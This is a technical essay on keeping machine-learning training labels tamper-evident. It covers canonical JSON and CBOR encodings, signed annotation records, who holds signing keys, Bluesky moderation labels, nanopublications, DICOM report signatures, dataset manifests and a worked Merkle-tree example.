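Some JSON parsers keep the last value for a repeated key and others keep the first. If the verifier's parser keeps the last, it reads the original record and accepts the signature. If the training program's parser keeps the first, the model learns "car". JCS forbids duplicate keys, and Rundgren and colleagues tell applications to check for them before acting on the data, but many ordinary parsers accept duplicates without warning, so the project has to test its own parser.

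Dates can cause false alarms because a parser that turns the text `2019-01-28T07:45:10Z` into a date object may write it back as `2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z`, which has a different digest. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to keep such values as plain strings until after canonicalisation. Their scheme also leaves Unicode text unchanged, so an "é" still has two possible digests unless the project converts all text to one form when annotators enter it.

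### Deterministic CBOR and RDF graphs

CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) stores much the same kinds of data as JSON in a compact binary format. By design, it allows several encodings of the same value. For example, the list [1, 2] can be encoded with its length at the start (`82 01 02`) or a stop marker at the end (`9f 01 02 ff`). *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) removes the choice by requiring the shortest encoding of every value, a stated length for every list and string, and keys in the order of their encoded bytes. The city's record takes 33 bytes in this form.

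Bormann's encoding keeps whole numbers and floating-point numbers as separate types. This can surprise a team that uses pandas, a popular Python library for tables, which by default converts a column of whole numbers to floating point if any value is missing. Class 12 then becomes 12.0, and its CBOR encoding changes. Under JCS, both come out as `12`. Programs often store a missing score as NaN ("not a number"), which JCS rejects. Bormann's encoding preserves different bit patterns for NaN, while Lundblade's allows only one.

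The rules are still changing. Bormann's draft expired in April 2026, and Lundblade's is dated July 2026. *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) proposes a narrower set of rules for applications whose developers want fewer choices. An older convention sorts shorter keys first, and one Rust library documented on docs.rs offers both that order and the newer one. The two orders agree when every key is text, as in the city's record, but differ for the integer keys 100 and −1. A specification that requires only "canonical CBOR" is therefore incomplete.

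RDF, the Resource Description Framework, represents data as a graph of three-part statements such as "clip1, has label, truck". The statements have no order, and the same graph can be written in several file formats. In *Making Digital Artifacts on the Web Verifiable and Reliable*, Kuhn and Dumontier (2015) put a hash of the graph into its web address and call the resulting address a *trusty URI*. Their software sorts the statements, writes each part on its own line, and hashes the resulting text with SHA-256. If the data contain their own address, the software first replaces the hash in that address with a blank space, because the hash can't be part of its own input.

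A test of trusty URIs used 156,026 nanopublications, which are small scientific statements in RDF, each converted into three file formats. Every statement got the same trusty URI in all three. When one byte was changed in each file, nearly all the altered files failed the check. The largest group of exceptions was 1,290 files in one format (0.83% of the files in that format), where the change fell in header lines that the Java library did not check properly. Those changes were harmless because the library still loaded the same graph, but they show that a digest of the content, unlike a digest of the file, depends on the parser.

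Hashing a graph is hard mainly because of *blank nodes*, which have no permanent name. One file might call an unnamed annotation `_:a` and another `_:b`, even though the graphs are the same. Kuhn and Dumontier give every such node a permanent name when they create the trusty URI, so a later check needs little more than sorting. On their server, checking a 2 GB file took about two minutes, and the largest file, at 177 GB, took about three hours. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024), a W3C standard, leaves the nodes unnamed in the original data and computes a label for each from the statements around it. This is fast on ordinary data, but an attacker can build a graph that takes unreasonably long to process, so software needs a limit at which it rejects the input.

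The three forms disagree about which records count as equal:

| Difference between two copies of a record | JCS | Deterministic CBOR | RDF graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the fields | Same digest | Same digest | Same digest |
| 4.50 or 4.5 | Same digest | Same digest | Different |
| 12 or 12.0 | Same digest | Different | Different |
| "é" as one character or two | Different | Different | Different |
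| Order of the entries in an ordered list | Different | Different | Different |

JCS is the natural choice for a project whose platform already exports JSON. RDF makes sense mainly for data that are already graphs. Whichever form a project adopts, it needs a schema, a written definition of the fields and their allowed values. The schema's designers must decide whether "Truck" is an acceptable spelling of "truck", whether a missing comment is an empty string or an absent field, and how to write a time. Bormann keeps such decisions separate from the encoding because CBOR alone has several ways to represent a timestamp. For a whole shard, the designers must also fix the order of the rows, for example by clip identifier.

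### Where one field ends and the next begins

A project that doesn't want JSON or CBOR may simply join the fields together and hash the result. Dahme prints a formula of this kind for the digest of one clip:

$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}(\mathrm{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,h_i^{\mathrm{wav}}\,\|\,h_i^{\mathrm{feat}})$$

Here $\mathrm{id}_i$ is the clip's identifier, $y_i$ its label, $h_i^{\mathrm{wav}}$ the hash of the recording and $h_i^{\mathrm{feat}}$ the hash of the spectrogram file. The symbol $\|$ means that one value follows directly after another.

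Suppose class 12 is "truck" and class 2 is "car". Joining the identifier `clip1` to the class `12` gives `clip112`, and so does joining `clip11` to `2`. If the file hashes are also equal, the input bytes are the same in both cases, so any hash function, including SHA-256, returns the same digest.

The attacker can easily get equal file hashes by using the same files, since renaming `clip1.wav` to `clip11.wav` doesn't change its contents or hash. The attacker then edits the record to read `clip11`, class 2, and the truck recording enters training as a car with its digest unchanged. The attack requires an unused identifier, because a check for duplicates would expose a second `clip11`, but projects that delete bad clips often have gaps in their numbering.

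Dahme's dataset does not have this problem. Its six classes can all be numbered with single digits, and if the labels are names instead, none of the six names ends with another. The problem arises when a project numbers more than ten classes, or has both "bus" and "minibus". The printed formula is ambiguous, but Dahme's code may separate the fields properly.

One repair is to write the length of each variable field in front of it:

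| Identifier and class | Joined directly | With length prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| `clip1`, `12` | `clip112` | `5:clip12:12` |
| `clip11`, `2` | `clip112` | `6:clip111:2` |

A program can read the prefixed version in only one way. It reads the number before the colon, takes that many bytes, and does the same for the next field. The two file hashes need no prefix because each is always 32 bytes long.

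A separator such as a comma also works if it can never occur inside a field. Otherwise the program must escape it. Kuhn and Dumontier, for example, end each part of a statement with a newline and write any newline inside a text value as `\n`. JSON and CBOR already mark where each field ends, so a program that hashes a canonical record in either format needs no extra code to separate the fields.

### What a record has to contain

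An unambiguous encoding protects only the fields that are in it. If a record says no more than "truck", its signature is valid beside any recording in the city's collection. A record that an attacker can't move to another item or another question needs at least seven fields, shown here with shortened digests:

```
{"annotator":"annotator-17",
 "guideline":"sha256:5b1e...",
 "item":"sha256:9c40...",
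 "label":"truck",
 "project":"city-traffic",
 "task":"vehicle-type",
 "vocabulary":"sha256:e7a2..."}
```

The item field holds a digest of the recording. If it held only the name `clip1`, an attacker could store the sound of a car under that name and keep the signed "truck" label. Some working systems accept this risk. The *Labels* specification for moderation labels in atproto, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, identifies a post by its address and makes the digest of a particular version optional. The signature must also cover the label. If it covers only the item, as with Sentry's digests of raw data, an attacker can write any label beside it.

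In a preference dataset, the item is a prompt and two answers in a particular order. If a record contains the label "answer 1 is better" but its item digest covers only the prompt, an attacker can swap the answers without invalidating the signature. The swap reverses the preference, exchanging $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the DPO loss just as a label flip would. The swap also goes undetected if a program sorts the two answers before hashing them. JCS preserves the order of lists, so a record that includes the digests of both answers as a list will expose the swap. The record can also identify the winner by its digest instead of by "1". If a platform shuffles the answers on screen, the label "left" is meaningless unless the record also shows which answer was on the left.

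The vocabulary field fixes what the label means. If records store class numbers and a separate file holds the names, an attacker can swap "car" and "truck" in that file without invalidating any signature. This does the same kind of damage as editing the data loader's table. Hugging Face's `datasets` library writes the names into the metadata of its Parquet files, where a digest computed from the rows alone would not cover them. A version number such as "v3" gives little protection if someone can edit the v3 file, so the field should contain the file's digest. atproto leaves the meaning of most labels to be explained outside the signed object.

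Guidelines can change while the label names stay the same. Suppose the city first tells annotators to count pickups as trucks and later tells them to count pickups as cars. Without a guideline digest, an attacker can take thousands of old records that correctly labelled pickups "truck" under the first instructions and pass them off as judgements made under the new ones.

The task identifier records which question the annotator answered. Many tasks share the same possible answers, so without it an attacker could take a "yes" given to "Can you hear a vehicle?" and attach it to "Can you hear a truck?". In language model training, an attacker could present a signed choice of the more *detailed* answer as a choice of the more *truthful* one.

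If a record omits the annotator's identity, an attacker can pass off copies of one annotator's label as labels from several people. Suppose three annotators label a clip "truck", "truck" and "car". An attacker can discard both truck records and submit two more copies of the car record. The majority vote is then "car", and every signature is valid. An annotator field would show that all three records came from the same person.

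The project field stops records from moving between collections. New annotators might practise on the same clips, with the same guidelines and question, before they start real work. Without it, an attacker could pick out their wrong labels from the practice project and submit them to the real one.

To keep records short, the city can put the question, guidelines, vocabulary and project name in one task file and include that file's digest in each record. Either way, the program that checks the signature must also compare every field with the value it expects. A record from the practice project has a valid signature, so only comparing the project name will keep it out of the training set. The program should also reject unknown fields, in case another program reads them.

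### Keeping a signature to one purpose

A platform may sign more than one kind of statement with the same key. Suppose it signs both annotation records and final labels this way, and the data loader looks only at the item and the label. For the clip with two votes for "truck" and one for "car", the correct final label is "truck". An attacker can take the signed annotation record that says "car" and present it as the final label. The loader would accept it because the item is right and the signature is genuine, even though the platform signed the record only as one person's opinion.

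*Domain separation* prevents this by making the purpose part of what the key signs. The signer puts a fixed tag $t$, such as `city-traffic/annotation/v1`, in front of the canonical record $R$ and signs

$$\text{SHA-256}(|t|\,\|\,t\,\|\,R)$$

where $|t|$ is the length of the tag, written in a fixed number of bytes. For final labels, the tag is `city-traffic/final-label/v1`. The data loader puts the final-label tag in front of whatever it receives before it checks the signature, so an annotation record fails. The loader must supply the tag itself. If it used a tag that arrived with the record, the attacker could simply send the annotation tag along with the annotation record.

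A `type` field inside the record can serve the same purpose if every kind of object the key signs has one and every verifier checks it. That is hard to guarantee when the key also signs objects in somebody else's format. The atproto specification acknowledges that its label signatures have no "domain differentiation", so a signed label could in principle also be a valid object of another kind, such as a login token. It warns implementers to keep unexpected fields out of anything they sign.

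Signing labels with a separate key is another defence. atproto gives label signing its own entry in an account's list of public keys, and a verifier that finds no such entry must reject the label without trying the account's other keys. However, the specification allows that entry to contain the same key that signs the account's other data, which removes the separation.

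## Signed annotation records and who made a label

A canonical record with a domain tag gives the signer one fixed sequence of bytes to sign. The project must still choose the signer, and that choice determines how much a valid signature reveals about who made the label.

A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the annotators named in its records made the judgements in them. Suppose that in March an administrator of the annotation platform writes a "car" record under the name of annotator 17, who never heard the clip. If the city hashes the exported file in April and nobody changes it afterwards, every later check against the digest will pass.

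A signature ties a record to a person through three links, and an attacker needs to break only one of them. The mathematics ties the record to a private key, and a register or certificate ties the key to a name. The name identifies the actual signer only if nobody else can use the key or the login that unlocks it.

### Signing and checking one record

Before the work begins, annotator 17's program generates a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. The city confirms who annotator 17 is and enters $pk$ under that name in its own register. For each clip, the signing then goes as follows:

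1. Annotator 17 listens to the clip and chooses "truck".
2. The program fills in the record, including the digests of the recording, the guidelines and the vocabulary.
3. It puts the record into canonical form and hashes it with the domain tag for annotation records, which gives the digest $d$.
4. It computes the signature $s=\mathrm{Sign}(sk,d)$. With Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, $s$ is 64 bytes long.
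5. It sends the record and $s$ to the platform.

Months later, the city's program checks the record before training:

1. It reads the name "annotator-17" and looks up $pk$ in the city's register.
2. It computes $d$ again from the record it received, supplying the tag itself.
3. It runs $\mathrm{Verify}(pk,d,s)$, which returns true or false.
4. It compares the project, the task and the other fields with the values it expects.
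5. It rejects the record if any of these checks fails or if the signature is missing.

A program that checks a signature must take the public key from the register. Some formats also enclose a copy of the key in the record for convenience. If the program uses the enclosed copy, an attacker can generate a new key pair, write a "car" record in annotator 17's name, sign it with the new private key and enclose the new public key. The signature passes, but this shows only that whoever made the enclosed key also signed the record.

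Even with the right public key, a valid signature shows only that someone who could use the secret key $sk$ signed those bytes. It doesn't show whether annotator 17 listened to the clip or meant to give that label.

### Whose key signs

The private key can belong to the annotator, the platform or the vendor that employs the annotator. The same record, with the same name in it, means something different in each case:

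| Key that signs | Meaning of a valid signature | Who could forge a record by annotator 17 | Who could deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own | Someone with annotator 17's key approved the record | Anyone who steals or borrows the key | Annotator 17, but only by claiming that someone else used the key |
| Platform's | The platform received the record from annotator 17's account | Platform staff who can use the key, and anyone with annotator 17's password | Annotator 17, but not the platform |
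| Vendor's | The vendor delivered the record as annotator 17's work | Vendor staff who can use the key | Annotator 17, but not the vendor |

Signatures made with annotators' own keys give the strongest evidence of who made a label. But when annotators work in a web browser, the platform supplies the page's code, which could show "truck" while using the key to sign "car". A separate signing program that displays the label before signing it would prevent this.

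Signing records with a platform's key prevents forgery by anyone who can write to the database but cannot use the key, such as an administrator at a hosting company. It does not prevent forgery by a thief who has annotator 17's password, because the platform will sign the thief's records as annotator 17's.

If the vendor signs the records with its own key, the city cannot tell how many people worked on a clip. One worker could file all three records under three names, and every signature would be valid. The vendor's signature is still useful in a dispute over bad labels, because the vendor cannot claim that somebody else supplied them.

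Giving every annotator a key does not help if the vendor generates the keys and keeps copies, because the vendor can then forge any annotator's signature. For more protection, annotators can sign with keys that only they hold, and the platform can sign the record and the annotator's signature together, so that a forger needs both the annotator's key and the platform's.

If annotator 17's private key leaks, anyone who has it can forge and backdate records, so annotator 17 can plausibly disown the genuine ones too. Dahme worries about this risk over a decade or more, because a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the private keys of Ed25519 and similar schemes. Dahme calls the threat "harvest-now, forge-later" and imagines an attacker who archives signed manifests until such a computer exists, though the forger would need only the public key. Dahme signs the pipeline's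 manifests with ML-DSA-65, a NIST-standardised scheme that Shor's algorithm does not break.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

Annotators lose laptops and forget passwords, and a key that has to stay secret for years is a burden on them. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that software developers use, ties signatures to logins instead. Its developers call this *keyless* signing, although there is still a key. For annotator 17, it would work like this:

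1. The annotator logs in to an account at an identity provider, which issues a token that contains the account's email address.
2. The signing program creates a key pair for this occasion and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the email address to the public key for a short time.
4. The program signs the record and can then discard the private key.
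5. Rekor, a public log, records the signing event.

The verifier checks the signature with the key in the certificate and compares the email address with the one it expects. It must also check the time in the log, $t_{\log}$, against the certificate's period of validity:

$$t_{\text{start}}\le t_{\log}\le t_{\text{end}}$$

A signature remains acceptable after its certificate expires, as long as the certificate was valid at the time of signing. According to Sigstore, this design avoids certificate revocation, which works badly at large scale.

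The keyless signature means that someone who could log in to annotator 17's account signed the record at about that time. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who takes over the account can therefore get a genuine certificate. The identity provider could also issue a token for any of its users, and whoever controls Fulcio could issue a certificate without a token. Sigstore's *Threat Model* covers all three compromises. It recommends protecting accounts with two-factor login and using tools to monitor the logs for unexpected uses of an identity.

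Someone who checks the logs can find such forgeries, but the logs do not prevent them. The city could compare each annotator's entries with the hours that person worked. If annotators log in through their employer's identity system, though, the employer can issue a token for any worker. The signature is then no better evidence of who made the label than one made with the vendor's key, except that it leaves a log entry.

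Public logs also reduce privacy, since anyone could look up the email addresses of the city's annotators and see when each of them worked. The city could run a private copy of the service, but it would control both the certificate authority and the log, so its annotators would have to trust the city.

Machine-learning developers already use this approach for finished models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and lists datasets as a later extension.

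### Moderation labels on Bluesky

The AT Protocol, which Bluesky runs on, has a working system of signed labels, though its main use is moderation. Users choose which moderation services, or *labelers*, to follow, and each labeler publishes judgements such as "spam" about posts and accounts. The atproto specification defines nine fields for a label:

| Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `ver` | Version of the label format, currently always 1 | Yes |
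| `src` | Identifier of the account that issued the label | Yes |
| `uri` | Address of the post or account | Yes |
| `cid` | Digest of one version of the post | No |
| `val` | The label itself, at most 128 bytes | Yes |
| `neg` | True if the label withdraws an earlier one | No |
| `cts` | Time of creation | Yes |
| `exp` | Time at which the label expires | No |
| `sig` | Signature | When services exchange full labels |

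The `src` field identifies the labeler's account, so a valid signature means that the service issued the label. No field identifies the moderator, so an employee, a volunteer or a classifier may have made the decision. The service's key is like a vendor's key in the city's project.

To sign a label, the labeler builds an object from only the specified fields, leaving out `sig`. It encodes the object in DAG-CBOR, a deterministic form of CBOR, and hashes the result with SHA-256. It then signs the 32 raw bytes of the digest. Other services will reject a signature made over the digest's 64 hexadecimal characters instead. The verifier finds the public key in the labeler's *DID document*, a public file that lists an account's current keys and server addresses.

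A labeler withdraws a label by publishing another with the same source, subject and value, a later time and `neg` set to true. Readers should then disregard the earlier judgement, but the withdrawal does not mean that the opposite is true. If a labeler withdraws "spam", nobody has judged the post to be legitimate, so a script that collected withdrawals as examples of "not spam" would create training labels that no labeler had assigned.

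The signature covers the creation timestamp, `cts`, so a service that passes the label on cannot change the date without detection. But the labeler can enter any date, and under the specification readers should not trust timestamps by default. Someone who has stolen the labeler's key can backdate a false label to before the theft. When two labels conflict, the one with the later `cts` is treated as current, so the thief could also date a false label far in the future and have it override later corrections.

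In atproto, services check signatures when they receive labels from each other, but often remove them before sending the labels to apps. This saves bandwidth, and atproto's designers assume that most apps will not check the signatures. A researcher who collects training labels through an app's interface may therefore get no evidence of who made them and have to trust the server that supplied them. The researcher should request the signed labels from each labeler and keep the signatures.

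The specification describes replacing a signing key as "difficult and disruptive" for a large labeler. The labeler has to stop signing, publish the new key in its DID document and resume signing with it. When someone later requests an old label, the labeler checks which key signed it and, if necessary, signs it again without changing its date. Some old labels still in the event stream will have signatures that no longer match, which the specification allows. A service that finds an invalid signature should fetch the DID document again and retry with any new key.

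A failed check can therefore mean either that someone forged the label or that the labeler has changed keys. Under the specification, each service decides whether to fetch new signatures or keep accepting old labels whose signatures no longer pass. Someone who archives labels for training can avoid this ambiguity by also storing the public key and the date they retrieved it from the DID document.

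### Nanopublications and the people behind their keys

Nanopublications, the small RDF statements that Kuhn and Dumontier used to test trusty URIs, record the origin of a statement in more detail. Each has three parts. The *assertion* is the statement itself, the *provenance* gives its origin, and the *publication info* records who made the nanopublication and when. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about bird diets. The assertion is that a hairy woodpecker ate a bark beetle in conifer woodland on a particular day in 1962. The provenance points to a study published in 1985. According to the publication info, a software tool created the record from a data repository attributed to the ecologist Allen Hurlbert and dated 2017.

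For a training label, the assertion would be that clip 1 contains a truck, and the provenance would name annotator 17 and the guidelines. The publication info holds the signature and the public key. The signature covers all three parts, so nobody can move the assertion to another provenance without invalidating the signature. However, if the platform's software signs the record, annotator 17's name in the provenance is only the platform's claim about who made the label.

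The record includes the public key but doesn't establish whose key it is. A separate signed nanopublication, called a *declaration*, links the key to an agent, usually by the agent's ORCID, an identifier for researchers. Anyone can write a declaration, so other users publish signed nanopublications endorsing the ones they believe.

*A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes how the network's servers turn endorsements into scores. Each server starts with a short list of trusted agents, who share a total score of at most 1. An agent with share $p$ keeps a tenth of it and passes the rest to the agents it endorses. If it endorses $n$ agents, and $m$ keys for one of them, each of that agent's keys receives

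$$r=\frac{0.9\,p}{n\,m}$$

An agent who starts with 0.1 units of trust and endorses ten colleagues, each with one key, keeps 0.01 and gives each colleague 0.009. If the agent also endorses 990 invented people, each of the thousand receives 0.00009. The agent still passes on 0.09 in total, so inventing people does not create more trust.

Someone who invents people can still create more trusted accounts. A server trusts any account whose share is at least $10^{-10}$, a threshold all 990 invented people easily exceed, and gives each trusted account a minimum quota of records to publish. If a project gave each trusted account one vote on a label, the inventor could win every vote. Weighting votes by score would prevent this. The researchers have proved that the total score cannot grow, but they leave tests against real attackers for future work.

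Most users never handle their keys because tools such as Nanodash, a web application that requires an ORCID login, generate and manage the keys for them (Knowledge Pixels, *How do users authenticate in the nanopublication system?*, 2026). If such a tool keeps the private keys on its server, its operator can sign as any user, just as an annotation platform could. The cited explanation is itself a nanopublication signed with a 1,024-bit RSA key. Nobody has publicly broken a key of that size, but NIST disallowed such keys for new signatures after 2013.

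### Counting signatures and counting people

On 4 May 2026, the researchers behind *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* took a snapshot of one public server. It held 79,672 signed nanopublications from 616 agents. They could attribute 73,603 of the records to keys in the trust network, and those records came from very few sources:

| Signer | Records | Share of attributable records |
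|---|---|---|
| One bot | 30,089 | 41% |
| The nine next most active agents | about 34,000 | about 46% |
| All other agents | about 9,600 | about 13% |

The bot's signatures in this collection can be valid, since the network allows software agents to have their own identities and keys. A valid signature identifies an agent, but the reader has to find out separately whether that agent is a person. Counting each signature as one human judgement would give a badly wrong picture of this collection.

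A bot's signature also doesn't rule out human involvement. This bot belongs to the FIP Wizard, a questionnaire tool that research communities use to describe how they manage their data. People may well have supplied the answers it signed, in which case its key works like a platform's key.

A person's name can be just as misleading about who made a label. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 10.8 million nanopublications in 2018 and found more than 47 million mentions of a creator or author, but only 41 different identifiers. 26 ORCIDs accounted for 86% of the mentions. Most of these records came from scripts that converted existing databases, rather than from people judging each statement. The figures cover named creators, not signatures, but a researcher who ran such a script could sign all of its output with a personal key.

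Each training label's record should state whether a person or a program made the judgement, and the project should treat that field as the signer's claim. Implausible speed is a useful warning. If one key signs 30,000 "human" labels in a day, a person working all 24 hours would have had less than three seconds for each.

### Signatures in medical reports

Hospitals have had a standard for signed expert judgements since 2001. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, includes *structured reports*, which hold findings as coded entries. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (Clunie, 2007) describes how a report can record the outline of a tumour and link it to the image on which an expert drew it. Medical models learn from labels like this outline.

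DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) describes a typical case in which the system signs a doctor's completed report with the doctor's certificate. A supervisor reviews the report, marks it as verified and adds a second signature. A later reader can check both signatures and confirm that the certificates were valid when the report was made and that the images have not changed since.

DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) requires a signed report to include a digest or signature for every image it lists as evidence. This serves the same purpose as the item digest in the city's records. The author's signature covers the whole content of the report and the time of the observation. The supervisor's signature must also cover the verified mark, the supervisor's identity and the time of verification.

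Each signature also has a code for its purpose. The codes listed in DCMTK, an open-source library for DICOM, include author, co-author, transcriptionist, verification and witness. An annotation project could likewise use separate domain tags for annotators, reviewers and the people who import files.

The hospital's software identifies the signer through a login or a smart card, and each hospital sets its own rules for issuing certificates, so a DICOM signature is only as reliable as the hospital's identity checks. The 2026 edition of DICOM also still allows the dated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although a note warns against MD5. A person who prepares reports for a doctor to sign could, in principle, use an MD5 collision just as the dishonest vendor would. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes new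 profiles without SHA-1 and adds elliptic-curve signatures such as Ed25519.

Few hospitals use digital signatures. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, reports that very few imaging devices can sign images. Hospitals have little reason to request signatures that their other equipment cannot handle, so vendors have little reason to offer them. The review also found no well-accepted standard for distributing and renewing certificates across equipment from different vendors. Where signed and unsigned images circulate together, an attacker can alter a signed image and delete its signature. A training project can guard against this only by rejecting every unsigned record.

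### Names without signatures

Datasets closer to training often name the annotator but don't protect the name from being changed. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for medical imaging datasets, puts a small JSON file beside each annotation. The file can record the annotator's name and credentials, the software, the minutes spent and the outcome of a review. It passes validation with just an annotator's name or identifier and either a date or the name of a tool. Anyone who can edit the file can change `radiologist_001` to `radiologist_002`, and it will still pass.

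In *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications*, Lek, de Groot and colleagues (2020) converted two collections of annotated news text, FactBank and PARC, into nanopublications. Annotators had marked events and how certain each one was in FactBank, and who said what in PARC. The conversion produced 7,784 nanopublications for FactBank's events, 10,948 for their certainty and 136 for PARC's annotations. Each annotation points to exact character positions in the text, and trusty URIs make later changes detectable.

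The publication info lists the ORCIDs of the people who made the nanopublications, but Lek and colleagues do not describe any digital signatures. Even if they had signed every record, the signatures would have been theirs and not the original annotators'. They also used their own judgement when they checked sentence boundaries by hand in 64 documents, added missing text tags to 17, and left out ten because FactBank had skipped some sentence numbers. A converter's signature would be good evidence of who made those decisions, but it would show only what the converter believed the annotators had decided about the labels.

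A team that buys labels can examine an export to find out whether its annotation platform signs them. Each record needs a signature, and the platform's operator has to publish the public key and the exact rule for turning a record into the bytes it signs. A username in a CSV column is not enough, because anyone who can edit the label can also edit the username.

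## Manifests, Merkle trees and missing records

Suppose each of the city's 3,000,000 annotation records carries a valid signature from the annotator who made it. A storage administrator deletes all three records for each of 5,000 truck clips. The city's program checks the remaining 2,985,000 signatures, finds every one valid, and trains the model on 22,000 truck clips instead of 27,000.

Deletion can also change a label. If the votes on a clip are "truck", "truck" and "car", the administrator can delete both truck records and leave "car" as the only vote. The administrator can also add 200,000 copies of signed car labels to the final set, which makes the model learn even more from cars, and the signature on every copy is genuine.

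Signatures don't detect these attacks because the verifier checks each record separately. If a collection of records passes, so does any subset of it, including the empty one, and so does the same collection with records repeated. To detect a missing record, the verifier needs a value that depends on the whole collection. The signer computes a *commitment* $c=C(R_1,\dots,R_n)$ from all $n$ records and signs it. The verifier recomputes $C$ from the records it received and compares the result with $c$.

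A collection is then complete exactly when it contains every record used to compute $c$. If it is infeasible to find two different collections with the same commitment, a matching commitment also rules out added and repeated records.

### A signed list of the shards

The simplest such commitment is a *manifest*, a signed list of files with their digests. For the city's final labels it could look like this, with the digests shortened:

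```
{"dataset":"city-traffic",
 "records":1000000,
 "shards":[
  {"name":"shard-0001.csv","bytes":64000,"sha256":"3f9a..."},
  ...
  {"name":"shard-1000.csv","bytes":64000,"sha256":"c07e..."}]}
```

The full list takes up a little over 100 KB, and the city signs it once. Before training, the job then does four things:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest.
2. It compares the names in the storage folder with the names in the list, and stops if a shard is missing or an extra one is present.
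3. It hashes each shard and compares the digest with the one in the list.
4. It loads the labels from the bytes it has just hashed.

An attacker who deletes truck labels from some shards changes those shards' digests. Deleting a whole shard leaves a name in the manifest with no matching file, and a new shard full of copied car labels has no entry there. The check for unlisted files is easy to forget. Without it, a job that hashes the 1,000 listed shards and then loads every CSV file in the folder will also train on the attacker's extra shard.

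The manifest protects only the files it lists. Many projects keep a separate text file that assigns each clip to the training set or the test set. If the manifest omits that file, an attacker can move 5,000 truck clips from the training list to the test list. This removes them from training just as deletion would, but every shard still matches its digest. An older manifest and its matching shards also pass all four steps, so the steps don't show whether the dataset is current.

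### What three published designs cover

Three published designs apply this idea to machine-learning data. Stokes and colleagues built the VAMP system at Microsoft. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts Content Credentials, an industry coalition's format for signed histories of media files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presents a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) as a standard for signing models and their associated files.

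The designs divide the data differently. VAMP can hash a whole file, consecutive chunks of fixed length, or individual minibatches, the small groups of examples a network processes together. Minibatch digests let a job check data during training, but the publisher must compute a separate set for every minibatch size a user might choose. For the city's million labels, sizes of 32, 64 and 128 would need 54,688 digests, or about 1.75 MB.

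C2PA gives a single-file dataset one credential. For a dataset of many files, it uses a *collection data hash*, an array that pairs each file's address with its digest. Text and binary datasets usually have no place for an embedded manifest, so C2PA puts it in a separate *sidecar* file. VAMP can also do this, storing the manifest of `training.csv` beside it as `training.csv.man`. One example in the C2PA guidance labels a file's digest as SHA-1, which new projects should not use.

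OpenSSF's format signs a list of all the files in a folder. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that implements the format can hash whole files or pieces of files, but nothing smaller. A mismatch in one of the city's shards would therefore leave 1,000 labels to examine. The tool hashes the folder again and compares the new list with the signed one, so it detects both added and missing files. But it ignores Git's files by default, and IBM, which signs models with this tool, tells users to exclude the `.git` folder. A loader that searched every subfolder for CSV files would also read a poisoned one that an attacker had hidden in `.git`.

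Labels are safest in VAMP, which computes its digests from the data and labels together when a dataset has both. C2PA lists annotations as something an attacker might tamper with, but a collection hash covers only the files in its array, and the worked example for training data includes three videos and no label file. OpenSSF's format likewise covers a label file only if it is in the signed folder. Its optional "annotations" section is for extra information about the bundle, not training labels.

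Some datasets have no label file and use the folder name as the label, as in `truck/clip1.wav`. The publisher signs the addresses in C2PA and the file paths in OpenSSF, so moving the clip to `car/` causes a mismatch. A program that compared only the digests of the files' contents would miss the move.

C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets, and suggests that others could then analyse the sets to "prove" that nobody had cherry-picked them. The credentials fix which files belong to each set, but they can't reveal files left out of all three. VAMP treats a dataset and its three splits as *facsimiles*, its term for objects that the publisher considers related. The publisher's signature on that relationship doesn't show that the splits add up to the full dataset, so the user has to compare the records to check that.

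| | VAMP | C2PA guidance | OpenSSF Model Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit with a digest | Chunk or minibatch | File | File or piece of a file |
| Labels | Hashed with the data | Only in listed files or addresses | Only in files or paths in the signed folder |
| Splits | Linked manifests | One credential for each split | Only as separate files, or in a listed split file |
| Order of the data | Fixed within a file | Fixed within a file; minibatches can have their own credentials | Fixed within a file |

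An attacker can poison a model by changing only the order in which it sees the data, as C2PA notes. All three designs fix the order of the labels inside a file, since swapping two rows changes the bytes. But the data loader usually shuffles the labels after the check. To fix the order the model sees, a project would also have to sign either the shuffling code and its random seed or a list of the shuffled order.

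There is little evidence from large label sets for any of the three. Stokes and colleagues describe an implementation of VAMP but report no measurements on training data. Sigstore classifies version 1.1.1 of its tool as alpha software. Maruseac and colleagues allow datasets in a signed bundle and plan to add details such as the sources of a model's training data. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed extending the method to datasets, with a single manifest for models, data and related files.

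### A Merkle tree by hand

To check one label against a manifest of shards, a user needs the manifest and all 64,000 bytes of the label's shard. With a Merkle tree, the check needs much less data. The tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. This digest, called the *root*, depends on every record.

Eight labels and a toy hash function are enough to see how the tree works. The labels, in order, are car, car, truck, car, bus, truck, car and car. Let car be 1, bus 2 and truck 3, and let the value of each record be its position followed by its class, so that the truck in position 3 becomes 33. To combine a left value $L$ with a right value $R$, take the last two digits of $3L+9R$. For records 3 and 4, that is $3\times33+9\times41=468$, which gives 68. The complete tree is:

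```
                      57
            78                  47
       22        68        23        42
     11   21   33   41   52   63   71   81
```
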